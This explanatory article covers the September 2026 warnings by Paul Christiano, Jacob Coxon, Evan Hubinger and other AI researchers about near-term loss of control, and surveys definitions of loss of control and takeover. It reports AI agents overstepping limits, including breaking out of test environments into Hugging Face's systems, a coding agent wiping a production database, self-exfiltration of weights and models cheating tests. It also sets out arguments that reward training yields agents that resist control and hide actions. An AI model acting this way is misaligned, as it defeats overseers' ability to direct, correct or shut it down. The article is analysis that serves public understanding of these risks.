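# The September 2026 warnings by Paul Christiano and other AI researchers of near-term loss of control

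## The events of 6 to 10 September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, several researchers who build or study the most capable AI systems warned publicly that people could soon lose control of such systems, and that most or all of humanity could die if that happened. "Loss of control" here means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems whose actions matter greatly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, drew by far the largest audience. A day later Paul Christiano, one of the founders of research into making advanced AI safe, published a statement on joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Coxon's colleagues and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton voiced related fears within the same few days. By 10 September news outlets were reporting all of this as a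 single story, with a fair number of the details wrong.

### Training, alignment and self-improvement

Developers train a frontier model (the industry's name for the most capable models of the day) in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they have a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They change the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to make later ones more accurate. Coxon worked on pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can work on software for hours with little supervision.

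No one writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes AI as "grown more than designed" and compares the study of what goes on inside a model to neuroscience. This creates the problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Those situations present most of the difficulty, because a model can behave well in every situation its developers thought to test and then do something else in a new one.

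Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each generation of AI systems helps produce a better one by improving the methods used to build it. The researchers discussed the two ideas together in nearly everything they wrote that week. They worried mostly about what existing models might soon help build, and much less about the models themselves.

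### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

On 28 July 2026 employees of several competing AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

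They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Press counts of the signatories range from 1,100 to nearly 1,400, mostly because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day of publication, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison put the figure at 1,324 on his blog.

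OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. On Sunday 6 September it published two posts on its website. In one, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. The other was an essay by Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out the tension between the two posts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also published a personal essay around this time. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he called a loss-of-control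 event "entirely possible" if nobody acts.

Much more senior people than Coxon had already given fairly strong warnings when he posted a thread on X on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic that day, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread.

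Coxon is British and was 27. He had spent three years on pretraining research, nearly all of it at OpenAI, which he left earlier in 2026. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees there wait six months for their shares to vest, so he left with none, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

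Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, which seems like the wrong word. In the interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. The thread also did not disclose any internal document or incident.

The thread passed 100 million views overnight and 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument itself made the difference. By September 2026 the public was already angry about data centres and had spent the summer reading about AI models that hacked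 their way out of tests.

The replies probably mattered too, because a current team leader at Anthropic backed Coxon, a departing junior researcher there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct, that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He added in a second post that he thought the risk from present models was low.

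Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to rise with seniority. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The only comment from Google DeepMind's side in these first days seems to have come from Alexander Turner, a former employee. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reported that Turner had left in June. He wrote that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been his "day job".

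Reports disagree on whether Hubinger answered on 8 or 9 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) places his post on the same night as Coxon's. Time zones seem to explain the disagreement, since Indian newspapers embedded Coxon's posts with the date 9 September.

### Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board

On Wednesday 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells the models, and appoints that company's directors. Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

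When Christiano posted his statement on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, readers asked him how much the committee could do. One of them quoted OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, under which the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Another reader objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it internally, before there is any release to halt.

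Christiano, unlike Coxon, had been a leading figure in the field for a decade. In 2016 he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers used it to train the early AI assistants.

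He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in April 2024 joined the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute. The government has since replaced that institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he was a senior technical adviser at the time of the appointment. The Foundation added that in that job he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

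Journalists have described Christiano in different ways. SiliconANGLE (2024), reporting on his government appointment, noted that others had called him a former "AI doomer". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. The second description is closer. For years he was the main counterweight in AI safety to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought alignment far harder than Christiano did. Yet in a 2016 essay, which a LessWrong reader found, Christiano was already "extremely unhappy" with what he then saw as a significant risk of trouble. He had long thought catastrophe possible, and what changed in September 2026 was mainly how soon he thought it might come.

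In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He cited Pachocki's essay with approval and said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He did not mention Coxon. He had presumably agreed to join before Coxon posted anything, since a board appointment can hardly be arranged in a day.

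Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* the same day. He is a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he too put the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within ten years, above 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also said that nobody really knows how to make one. He had previously put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%.

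### Errors in the coverage

On the morning of 10 September, Semafor reported that top AI pioneers had "backed" the Anthropic researcher's warning, naming Christiano and Hinton. That is roughly right for Hinton, whom the BBC had asked directly about the 10% figure, but misleading for Christiano. His conclusions overlap with Coxon's, but he was not responding to Coxon, and he did not make the central accusation in Coxon's thread, that two named companies were behaving irresponsibly. Mint distinguished Christiano's position from Coxon's in the body of its report.

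Mint's opening sentence called Christiano OpenAI's "newly appointed safety official", which suggests an employee who reports to the company's management, but he joined the board that oversees management. Semafor reported that he was joining a "nonprofit safety team", and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as a director of both boards.

The worst error appears in the version of CNN's report carried by the Boston television station WHDH, which put Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans in the next decade at under 10%. Hubinger had typed ">10%", and someone presumably misread the sign. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave the figure correctly. A few days later, The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) attributed it to Coxon, whose thread contains no probability.

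CNN also overstated the July letter, describing it as a call for the government to regulate AI and slow its pace. The signatories had asked only for help building the means to slow down.

Coverage of Coxon also contained errors. Fortune ran the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) under a headline about what he saw in three years "at the lab", although he had spent four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) wrongly dated the thread to Monday. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what anyone should do. This is partly fair, since he proposed no bill and identified no specific misconduct to correct, but he did support agreements between US labs on pacing and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary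 ban on improving model capabilities.

*'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times, wrongly dated the essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to 13 September. That date would make it seem that he was responding to the uproar over Coxon, but he published the essay two days before the uproar began.

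## What the researchers agreed on and where they differed

Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI "backed the claim". But Coxon had made at least five claims, and his colleagues' support varied widely from one to another. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to build superintelligence that improves itself, that neither company acts responsibly, that nobody should launch such a gamble from inside a private company, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

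Most of the public support was for the claim about belief, and some was for the claim about the race. Hardly anyone still working at the two companies explicitly endorsed the accusation of irresponsibility, and nobody seems to have endorsed the ban.

### What the builders believe

Coxon wrote that the belief was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". He was describing other people's views, which those people could confirm.

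TheWrap (2026) prints posts by two senior colleagues, Hubinger and Marks. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Marks wrote that AI developers in general fear extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which he thought could come "in the next few years".

The researchers' warnings differed in the outcomes and periods they covered. Coxon meant the death of everyone by about 2030. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the ten years to 2036, and he gave no figure for the end of the decade. Marks's "next few years" is closer to Coxon's deadline, but his "similarly bad outcomes" presumably include futures in which many people survive without any say in what happens to them. Axios combined the three into a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which doesn't quite match Hubinger's ten-year estimate. Nathan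 Lambert, an AI researcher who works outside the big labs and writes the newsletter Interconnects, complained that people in this debate use "existential risk" to mean very different things, but he credited Hubinger with at least being clear.

It is harder to tell how many of the people building AI share the belief. Coxon also wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Perhaps someone can believe that AI may kill everyone without having taken it in, but "the people building AI" then seems too broad. Lambert wrote that many employees of the leading labs genuinely hold views like Coxon's. He called them a substantial group, though he was not sure they are a majority. He had no reason to exaggerate their number, because he thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. The public evidence doesn't seem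 to support a much stronger claim than his.

The news site Zeteo gathered nine posts from those three days, including Coxon's and Hubinger's, mainly to ask why the writers had waited so long. Two came from other current members of Anthropic's technical staff. Drake Thomas wrote that he and his colleagues would give up all their equity for what one of Zeteo's readers called "a 1% improvement in humanity's chances". Anna Wang wrote in a personal capacity and mentioned both Anthropic and a former employer.

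Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, allowed that literal extinction was possible but said he was "heartened", apparently by the company. Zeteo responded that OpenAI spends millions lobbying against regulation. It also counted Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, among those who agreed with Coxon.

Turner had left Google DeepMind in June, but Andreas Kirsch, who was still a research scientist there, also posted, and wondered whether doing so would get him into "(more) trouble". Geoffrey Irving had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI before he co-founded an organisation called Resolution, where he is chief scientist. He wrote more cautiously than Coxon, saying that "we will have to act despite uncertainty".

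### The race, and whether the companies are irresponsible

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they sincerely believed nobody else would act responsibly. He considered the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he never called it fake, as The Next Web pointed out.

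Marks largely confirmed that AI developers are racing. He wrote that they carry on despite the risk because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible competitors. Coxon attributed Anthropic's racing to its beliefs about competitors. Marks, who still works there, was writing about developers in general, but his account is harsher in one respect because it includes commercial incentives. He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely.

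The companies' conduct that week fits the description. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August. The training began very soon after the company's two-week halt. But both companies had paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions, so they were not simply ignoring the danger.

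Hubinger disagreed with Coxon about responsibility. He wrote, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", but conceded that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. In his second post, he added that present models worried him little and that his concern was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

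TheWrap overstated the agreement when it wrote that Hubinger had "shockingly confirmed" Coxon's comments. The "here" in Hubinger's "Jacob is correct here" most naturally refers to the belief that AI could kill everyone, because he restates that belief immediately afterward. He did not repeat the accusation that Anthropic acts irresponsibly, and "trying its best" reads like a polite refusal to do so. Benton's "broadly accurate", which Lichtenberg quotes, might also cover the accusation, but "broadly" allows for a lot of disagreement.

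Coxon and Hubinger could both be right about the facts, since a company can try its best at something it should not be attempting. They probably disagree about whether taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. Coxon thought it was and left. Marks said he stays at Anthropic to work on safety because he hopes his work will reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes. Someone who finds that convincing will prefer a careful company at the front of the race to a careless one, and will judge Anthropic by how careful it is. Coxon rejected that standard. He thought that trying to "speedrun alignment", or solve it in a hurry while capabilities advance rapidly, would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

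That criticism applies to an approach the two companies largely share, which treats building stronger models as part of making AI safe. Nolan reports that both hope more powerful models will work out how to build safer successors. Executives at both told him that more capable models mostly follow users' intentions better, but that the consequences are worse when they don't. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence suggests that this hope had not yet been developed into a plan.

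Lambert agreed with part of Coxon's accusation but rejected the fear behind it, that the labs would kill everybody. He thought the labs did not seem to be watching their models closely enough, and he blamed frantic competition. He noted that in some cases OpenAI had not known for weeks about hacks its models were carrying out.

### A private company's gamble, and a ban

Coxon called entering what he termed the "endgame" a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Slack is a chat program that many technology companies use for daily work. He meant that the people at one company should not make a decision that affects everyone.

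No current employee seems to have endorsed this directly. Christiano came closest. He wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need "domestic and international coordination", which implies that no company can manage it alone. But he also thought leading developers "have a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation". They could improve their safety measures, share evidence about the risks openly, work towards common standards and slow down "as necessary". He was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls one of these developers. He thought outsiders should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Under that standard, a private company may still take the lead, provided other people can check what it does.

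Coxon was more or less alone in suggesting a ban, and he did so tentatively. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American labs "more viable", but he did not feel the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he named a ban only as one example of the "costly actions" that preventing one might require. Marks attached the July staff letter to his thread, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. That letter asks for tools to slow development, which is well short of a ban.

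### How the companies replied

Anthropic did not dispute anything Coxon or Hubinger had written. A spokesperson told CNN that the company had "always been transparent" about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that it builds models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, so it seems to have answered only some outlets. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have replied to the posts in the first few days.

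In a further statement on 9 September, Anthropic said the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". CNN presented this as agreement with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But Anthropic was referring to the release of models, not their development. The difference matters because a company could hold back a release for months while using the unreleased model to build the next one, and Hubinger and Christiano were worried about AI systems building better AI systems.

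In an August risk assessment quoted by International Business Times, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its current models as low, including harm arising from automated research and development. But it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, and wrote that "we are seeing early signs of potential acceleration". Hubinger pointed readers to the company's risk report in his second post. His remark about present models matched the company's existing position, and his worry about what comes next partly did too. He went further than the company by giving a number and by saying flatly that there was no plan.

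The heads of the companies were more forthcoming once the story had grown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Amodei had already told the New York Times in February that he expected something to go wrong with somebody's AI system, "hopefully not ours". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. Coxon had accused the labs of being irresponsible, and Huang said the same of predictions of armageddon.

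### Christiano's argument

Posts on X leave little room for reasons. Coxon and his colleagues mostly reported what they and others believe, along with a few facts that had alarmed them. Christiano set out an argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may be able to do all the work of AI research, with no need for human researchers, within several months to several years.
2. The resulting loop may be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster for some time, and so produce superintelligence.
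3. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and this may produce agents that undermine human control.
4. An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and would quickly make failure costlier.
5. The AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

He concluded that there is a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

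Christiano cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He called his own forecast "extremely uncertain" and thought it could easily take several years.

An intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop. Once AI systems do the research, a better training method yields better AI researchers, and more of them for the same computing power, which can then look for the next improvement. Two obstacles could slow or stop this loop. Improvements may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes computing power, which doesn't grow just because the researchers get smarter. Christiano thought the existing evidence was very uncertain but suggested that the loop might overcome both obstacles. In that case, he wrote, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years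 since the Transformer, the neural network design that most language models use. He believed this would result in superintelligence.

Christiano's premise about training, which is unrelated to speed, is that an agent could come to pursue goals that merely coincided with high scores, or "reward", during reinforcement learning. It might then have reason to seek power and resources, resist human control and hide what it had done. He wrote that this had long seemed possible in theory, and that public evidence from recent incidents suggested it was more than that.

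The fourth premise connects these two otherwise independent lines of thought. Agents that undermine control could do serious damage without an explosion, though people would probably have time to notice and correct them. An explosion would be much less frightening if developers could already rely on their systems to do as intended. Christiano worried about both happening at once, because researchers would then face a harder version of a problem they have not solved, with far less time and much more at stake.

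Christiano wrote that automation "could" come soon, that the loop "might" be strong enough and that training "could" motivate agents to undermine control. An argument for a meaningful risk can rest on uncertain premises, as long as none of them is too unlikely. He was much firmer in saying that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. So he seems to have been unsure mainly about whether superintelligence will arrive before alignment improves, which may be why his rough overall estimates, 4% over one year and 15% over three, are lower than that expectation might suggest.

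Semafor quoted Christiano as warning that "Most people could die". He did write those words, but about what could happen if people built superintelligence without better alignment and then lost control of it.

### Which of his premises the others shared

The researchers agreed most about the state of alignment. Hubinger's "not clearly on track" is close to Christiano's wording, and Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Pachocki had said much the same two days before Coxon's thread. Christiano's premise is somewhat broader. Hubinger and Marks were writing about a technical problem, while Christiano also had in mind how companies oversee risk and whether they coordinate. In principle, an industry that hadn't solved alignment could still keep the risk acceptable by not building superintelligence until it had.

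Hubinger and Coxon both assumed that AI systems will improve their successors and that superintelligence may result. Neither gave a date for full automation or discussed what might slow self-improvement. Hubinger reported only that it was going faster than Anthropic had expected, which is some evidence for Christiano's timing but little evidence about whether progress would then explode. Nolan reports that Pachocki also thought it risky to race towards models that build their own successors. Among the people who spoke up that week, only Christiano gave reasons for expecting an explosion and said how large it might be.

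Lambert rejected this part of the argument. He expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up research but people and organisations remain bottlenecks, and models that are superhuman at mathematics and software stay weak at intuition and creativity.

Hubinger agreed, at least implicitly, that an explosion raises the stakes, since he called present models low-risk and worried about the superintelligence that might follow. Coxon made a related point when he asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start a "superintelligent RL [reinforcement learning] run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He did not say how he thought such training would affect that mind.

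Only Christiano argued that training for reward would turn agents against human control. Marks came close to this argument when he wrote that AIs "frequently severely misbehave" and cited models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". But he did not explain why they did it.

Lambert found the same kind of incident fairly reassuring. He thought the agents were trying to complete their assigned task, using skills nobody knew they had. He called this "a huge win" because, roughly speaking, "the AIs are doing what we told them to do". One of his readers objected that the agents had known hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and that this had very rarely stopped them. Christiano would presumably consider an agent that breaks into another company's systems to finish its task a good example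 of what he fears.

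## What "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" means

Christiano did not define "loss of control" in September, or say how much harm he would call catastrophic or what would make the loss irreversible. Most of his readers on LessWrong presumably knew roughly what he meant. But other people use the phrase for anything from a coding agent that ignores an instruction to machines that rule the Earth, so the warning can sound trivial or absurd depending on which meaning a reader has in mind.

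### Official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, has the strictest official definition. It requires that at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control", and that getting it back under control would be "extremely costly or impossible". If thieves copy a model and control it themselves, it doesn't meet this definition, even though it is outside its developer's control. Neither does an alarming lapse that people can easily put right.

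The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this left it unclear whether recovery at enormous cost would count as a path. The new wording includes losses that people could reverse only at enormous cost.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, uses a much broader definition. Companies that sign it promise to assess, among other things, risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not require the loss to be permanent. Stix and colleagues point out that by this standard people have arguably lost control many times already. A user whose model cheats on a test cannot reliably direct it, and one coding agent wiped a company's production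 database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

They are right if losing any one of the three abilities is enough. In ordinary English, though, someone who has lost the ability to read or write can do neither. If the definition works the same way, people still control an agent that ignores its instructions but stops when they turn it off. The drafters probably meant that losing any one ability is enough, since a code about assessing risks should catch problems early.

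California's frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), uses "loss of control" without defining it. Developers must report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The law adds a condition about harm that the other two definitions lack, but it doesn't require the loss to be hard to reverse.

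The September warnings make the most sense if loss of control means that people have lost every means of directing, correcting or shutting down AI systems whose actions matter greatly. This meaning draws on all three definitions.

Christiano gave his own definition in November, in the first of three lectures in Toronto that he and Wiblin later released as a podcast. By then he was speaking of an "AI takeover". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. This is narrower than loss of control in general, because AI agents could escape everyone's control without ruling anything. It is probably close to what he meant in September by "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

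### How much harm is catastrophic

Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and if the model does one of several listed things, such as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A bad air crash would reach that level of harm, whereas Christiano wrote of most people dying.

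Stix and colleagues tried to map the range between the two. In 130 works they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate a cost for. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with human extinction at the top. Following a US government risk assessment, they count a disaster as a national-level event if it costs more than $1.4 billion, and even the least costly scenario is about twenty times that. They call anything below that threshold a "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control is above it but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction.

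The graph plots twelve scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But both values come from the same cost estimate, so the points can only form a diagonal line. The graph therefore can't show a small harm that lasts forever or an enormous one that ends in a week. In each of those cases, only one of Christiano's two adjectives, "catastrophic" and "irreversible", would apply.

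Measuring catastrophe in money also leaves out the loss of the power to decide the future, which he seems to consider a catastrophe in itself. He said in the lecture that even if nobody died, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

### What would make the loss irreversible

Christiano's words "irreversible" and "permanently" cover only the "impossible" cases in the international report's phrase "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A country that had to switch off most of its data centres to get rid of rogue agents would suffer severe disruption, but it would regain control.

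People might be unable to shut down every copy of a model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and an agent that sent this file to computers in several countries could still be running after its developer had shut down all of its own machines. The international report describes a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. Models still could not reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing at the time. But the report came out in February 2026, and agents have since broken out of real test environments, so this limit may no longer hold.

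Systems able to resist correction wouldn't need to hide, because people who knew where they were would still be unable to do anything about them. The report mentions offensive capabilities that could deter people from trying to regain control, and Christiano's comparison with the US military describes an advanced version of this deterrence.

Dependence could have the same result without any resistance. Suppose AI had run a country's electricity grid for twenty years and the engineers who could run it by hand had retired. Switching the AI off might then kill more people than leaving it on. The international report calls this passive loss of control and mostly sets it aside. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual loss as the most likely kind, in which models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. Christiano's argument in September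 was about active loss of control, in which agents undermine control.

Calling a loss of control irreversible is partly a forecast, because on the day it happened people would know only that their attempts to regain control had failed so far. The term also refers to control rather than to the harm done, so a loss of control that killed thousands would still be reversible if people later regained control.

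### Breaches, misuse, extinction and handover

The July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems was a security breach. OpenAI lost control of particular agents for a while, and then people stopped them. The EU code lists large-scale cyberattacks as a separate risk from loss of control and gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon made a similar distinction on CNN. He said present models could perhaps hack into something and badly damage infrastructure, but were not intelligent enough to outsmart people at the level that would lead to extinction. A breach could still become loss of control if people failed to end it.

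Misuse differs from loss of control because a person stays in charge. Someone who orders an AI system to attack a power station, and could call it off, has not lost control of it. The two can be confused because American defence documents, as Stix and colleagues found, sometimes use "loss of control" to mean an adversary gaining control of a weapon. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. The international report considers people who might direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think reducing that control is desirable. Control is lost once neither they nor anyone else can stop the system.

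Extinction may follow loss of control, but either could happen without the other. A group could in principle use an obedient AI system to design a plague that killed everyone, without ever losing control of the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that people could also lose control permanently without dying out, and perhaps without a catastrophe, though it says most such futures would probably be bad, with people marginalised indefinitely.

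Handing decisions over to AI is harder to separate from loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "passively ceding control" in its definition, provided there is no clear way to regain it. That proviso seems right, because people who can take back a decision they delegated still control it.

Dario Amodei made a different distinction in November, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from having AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The blog thezvi, which prints Amodei's reply in full, suspects that the AI companies have no workable alternative to letting AI take charge once they build superintelligence. Amodei's distinction concerns what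 people hand over, which matters for legitimacy, but loss of control depends on whether they could take it back. People might delegate many separate tasks, each harmless to delegate, until nobody knows how to run the government without AI.

### Four hard cases

*An agent breaks out and its developer shuts it down within days.* This is not loss of control under the international report's definition, because the developer regained control without intolerable harm or expense. It probably is under the EU code, at least on the broad reading, because nobody could reliably direct or stop the model for some days. In California it would be a reportable loss of control only if someone was hurt. Christiano's phrase clearly excludes it. This assumes the developer shut down every copy, which may be hard to know.

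*Agents persist on rented computers but do little harm.* They might earn enough to pay their own bills and hide among millions of ordinary customers, so that finding them all would be extremely costly. The international report's definition seems to include them, because neither of its two conditions requires harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts that definition on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks, but the wording doesn't do that. Under the definition that suits the September warnings, these agents don't count, because their actions don't yet matter greatly. The loss of control would be irreversible but not catastrophic. Most people would still want the agents gone, since agents that nobody can remove may later get hold of better models.

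*A government lets AI run its ministries and could stop but never does.* People have not lost control here, because control is an ability and the government still has it. Even the Singapore definition, which covers passive cases, requires that there be no clear path back. But the government must be able to stop in practice. If ministers had the legal power to switch the AI off but nobody was left who could pay pensions or inspect hospitals without it, the case would have become loss of control by dependence, probably without anyone noticing when.

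*A superintelligence rules and treats people well.* This fairly clearly counts if the superintelligence would not step down when people asked it to. (If it would, people are in much the same position as the government with its ministries.) The international report's definition has no exception for kind rulers, and the case fits Christiano's definition of a takeover. California's law would not require a report unless there was an injury. Stix and colleagues exclude good outcomes from their scope.

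A definition can't settle whether losing control to AI systems that treat people kindly would be catastrophic. Christiano would call it catastrophic because people would no longer govern themselves. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might consider it the best thing that ever happened, and would need another reason to fear it, such as doubt that the kindness would last.

### From losing control to dying

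In September, the researchers switched fairly freely between discussing these events. Coxon's thread was about everyone dying, but he then told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", which is a different and earlier event. The two claims are consistent if people lose control in 2027 and die as a result by 2030, though he doesn't seem to have said how loss of control would lead to everyone's death. Hubinger's estimate was for AI killing all humans, not for loss of control.

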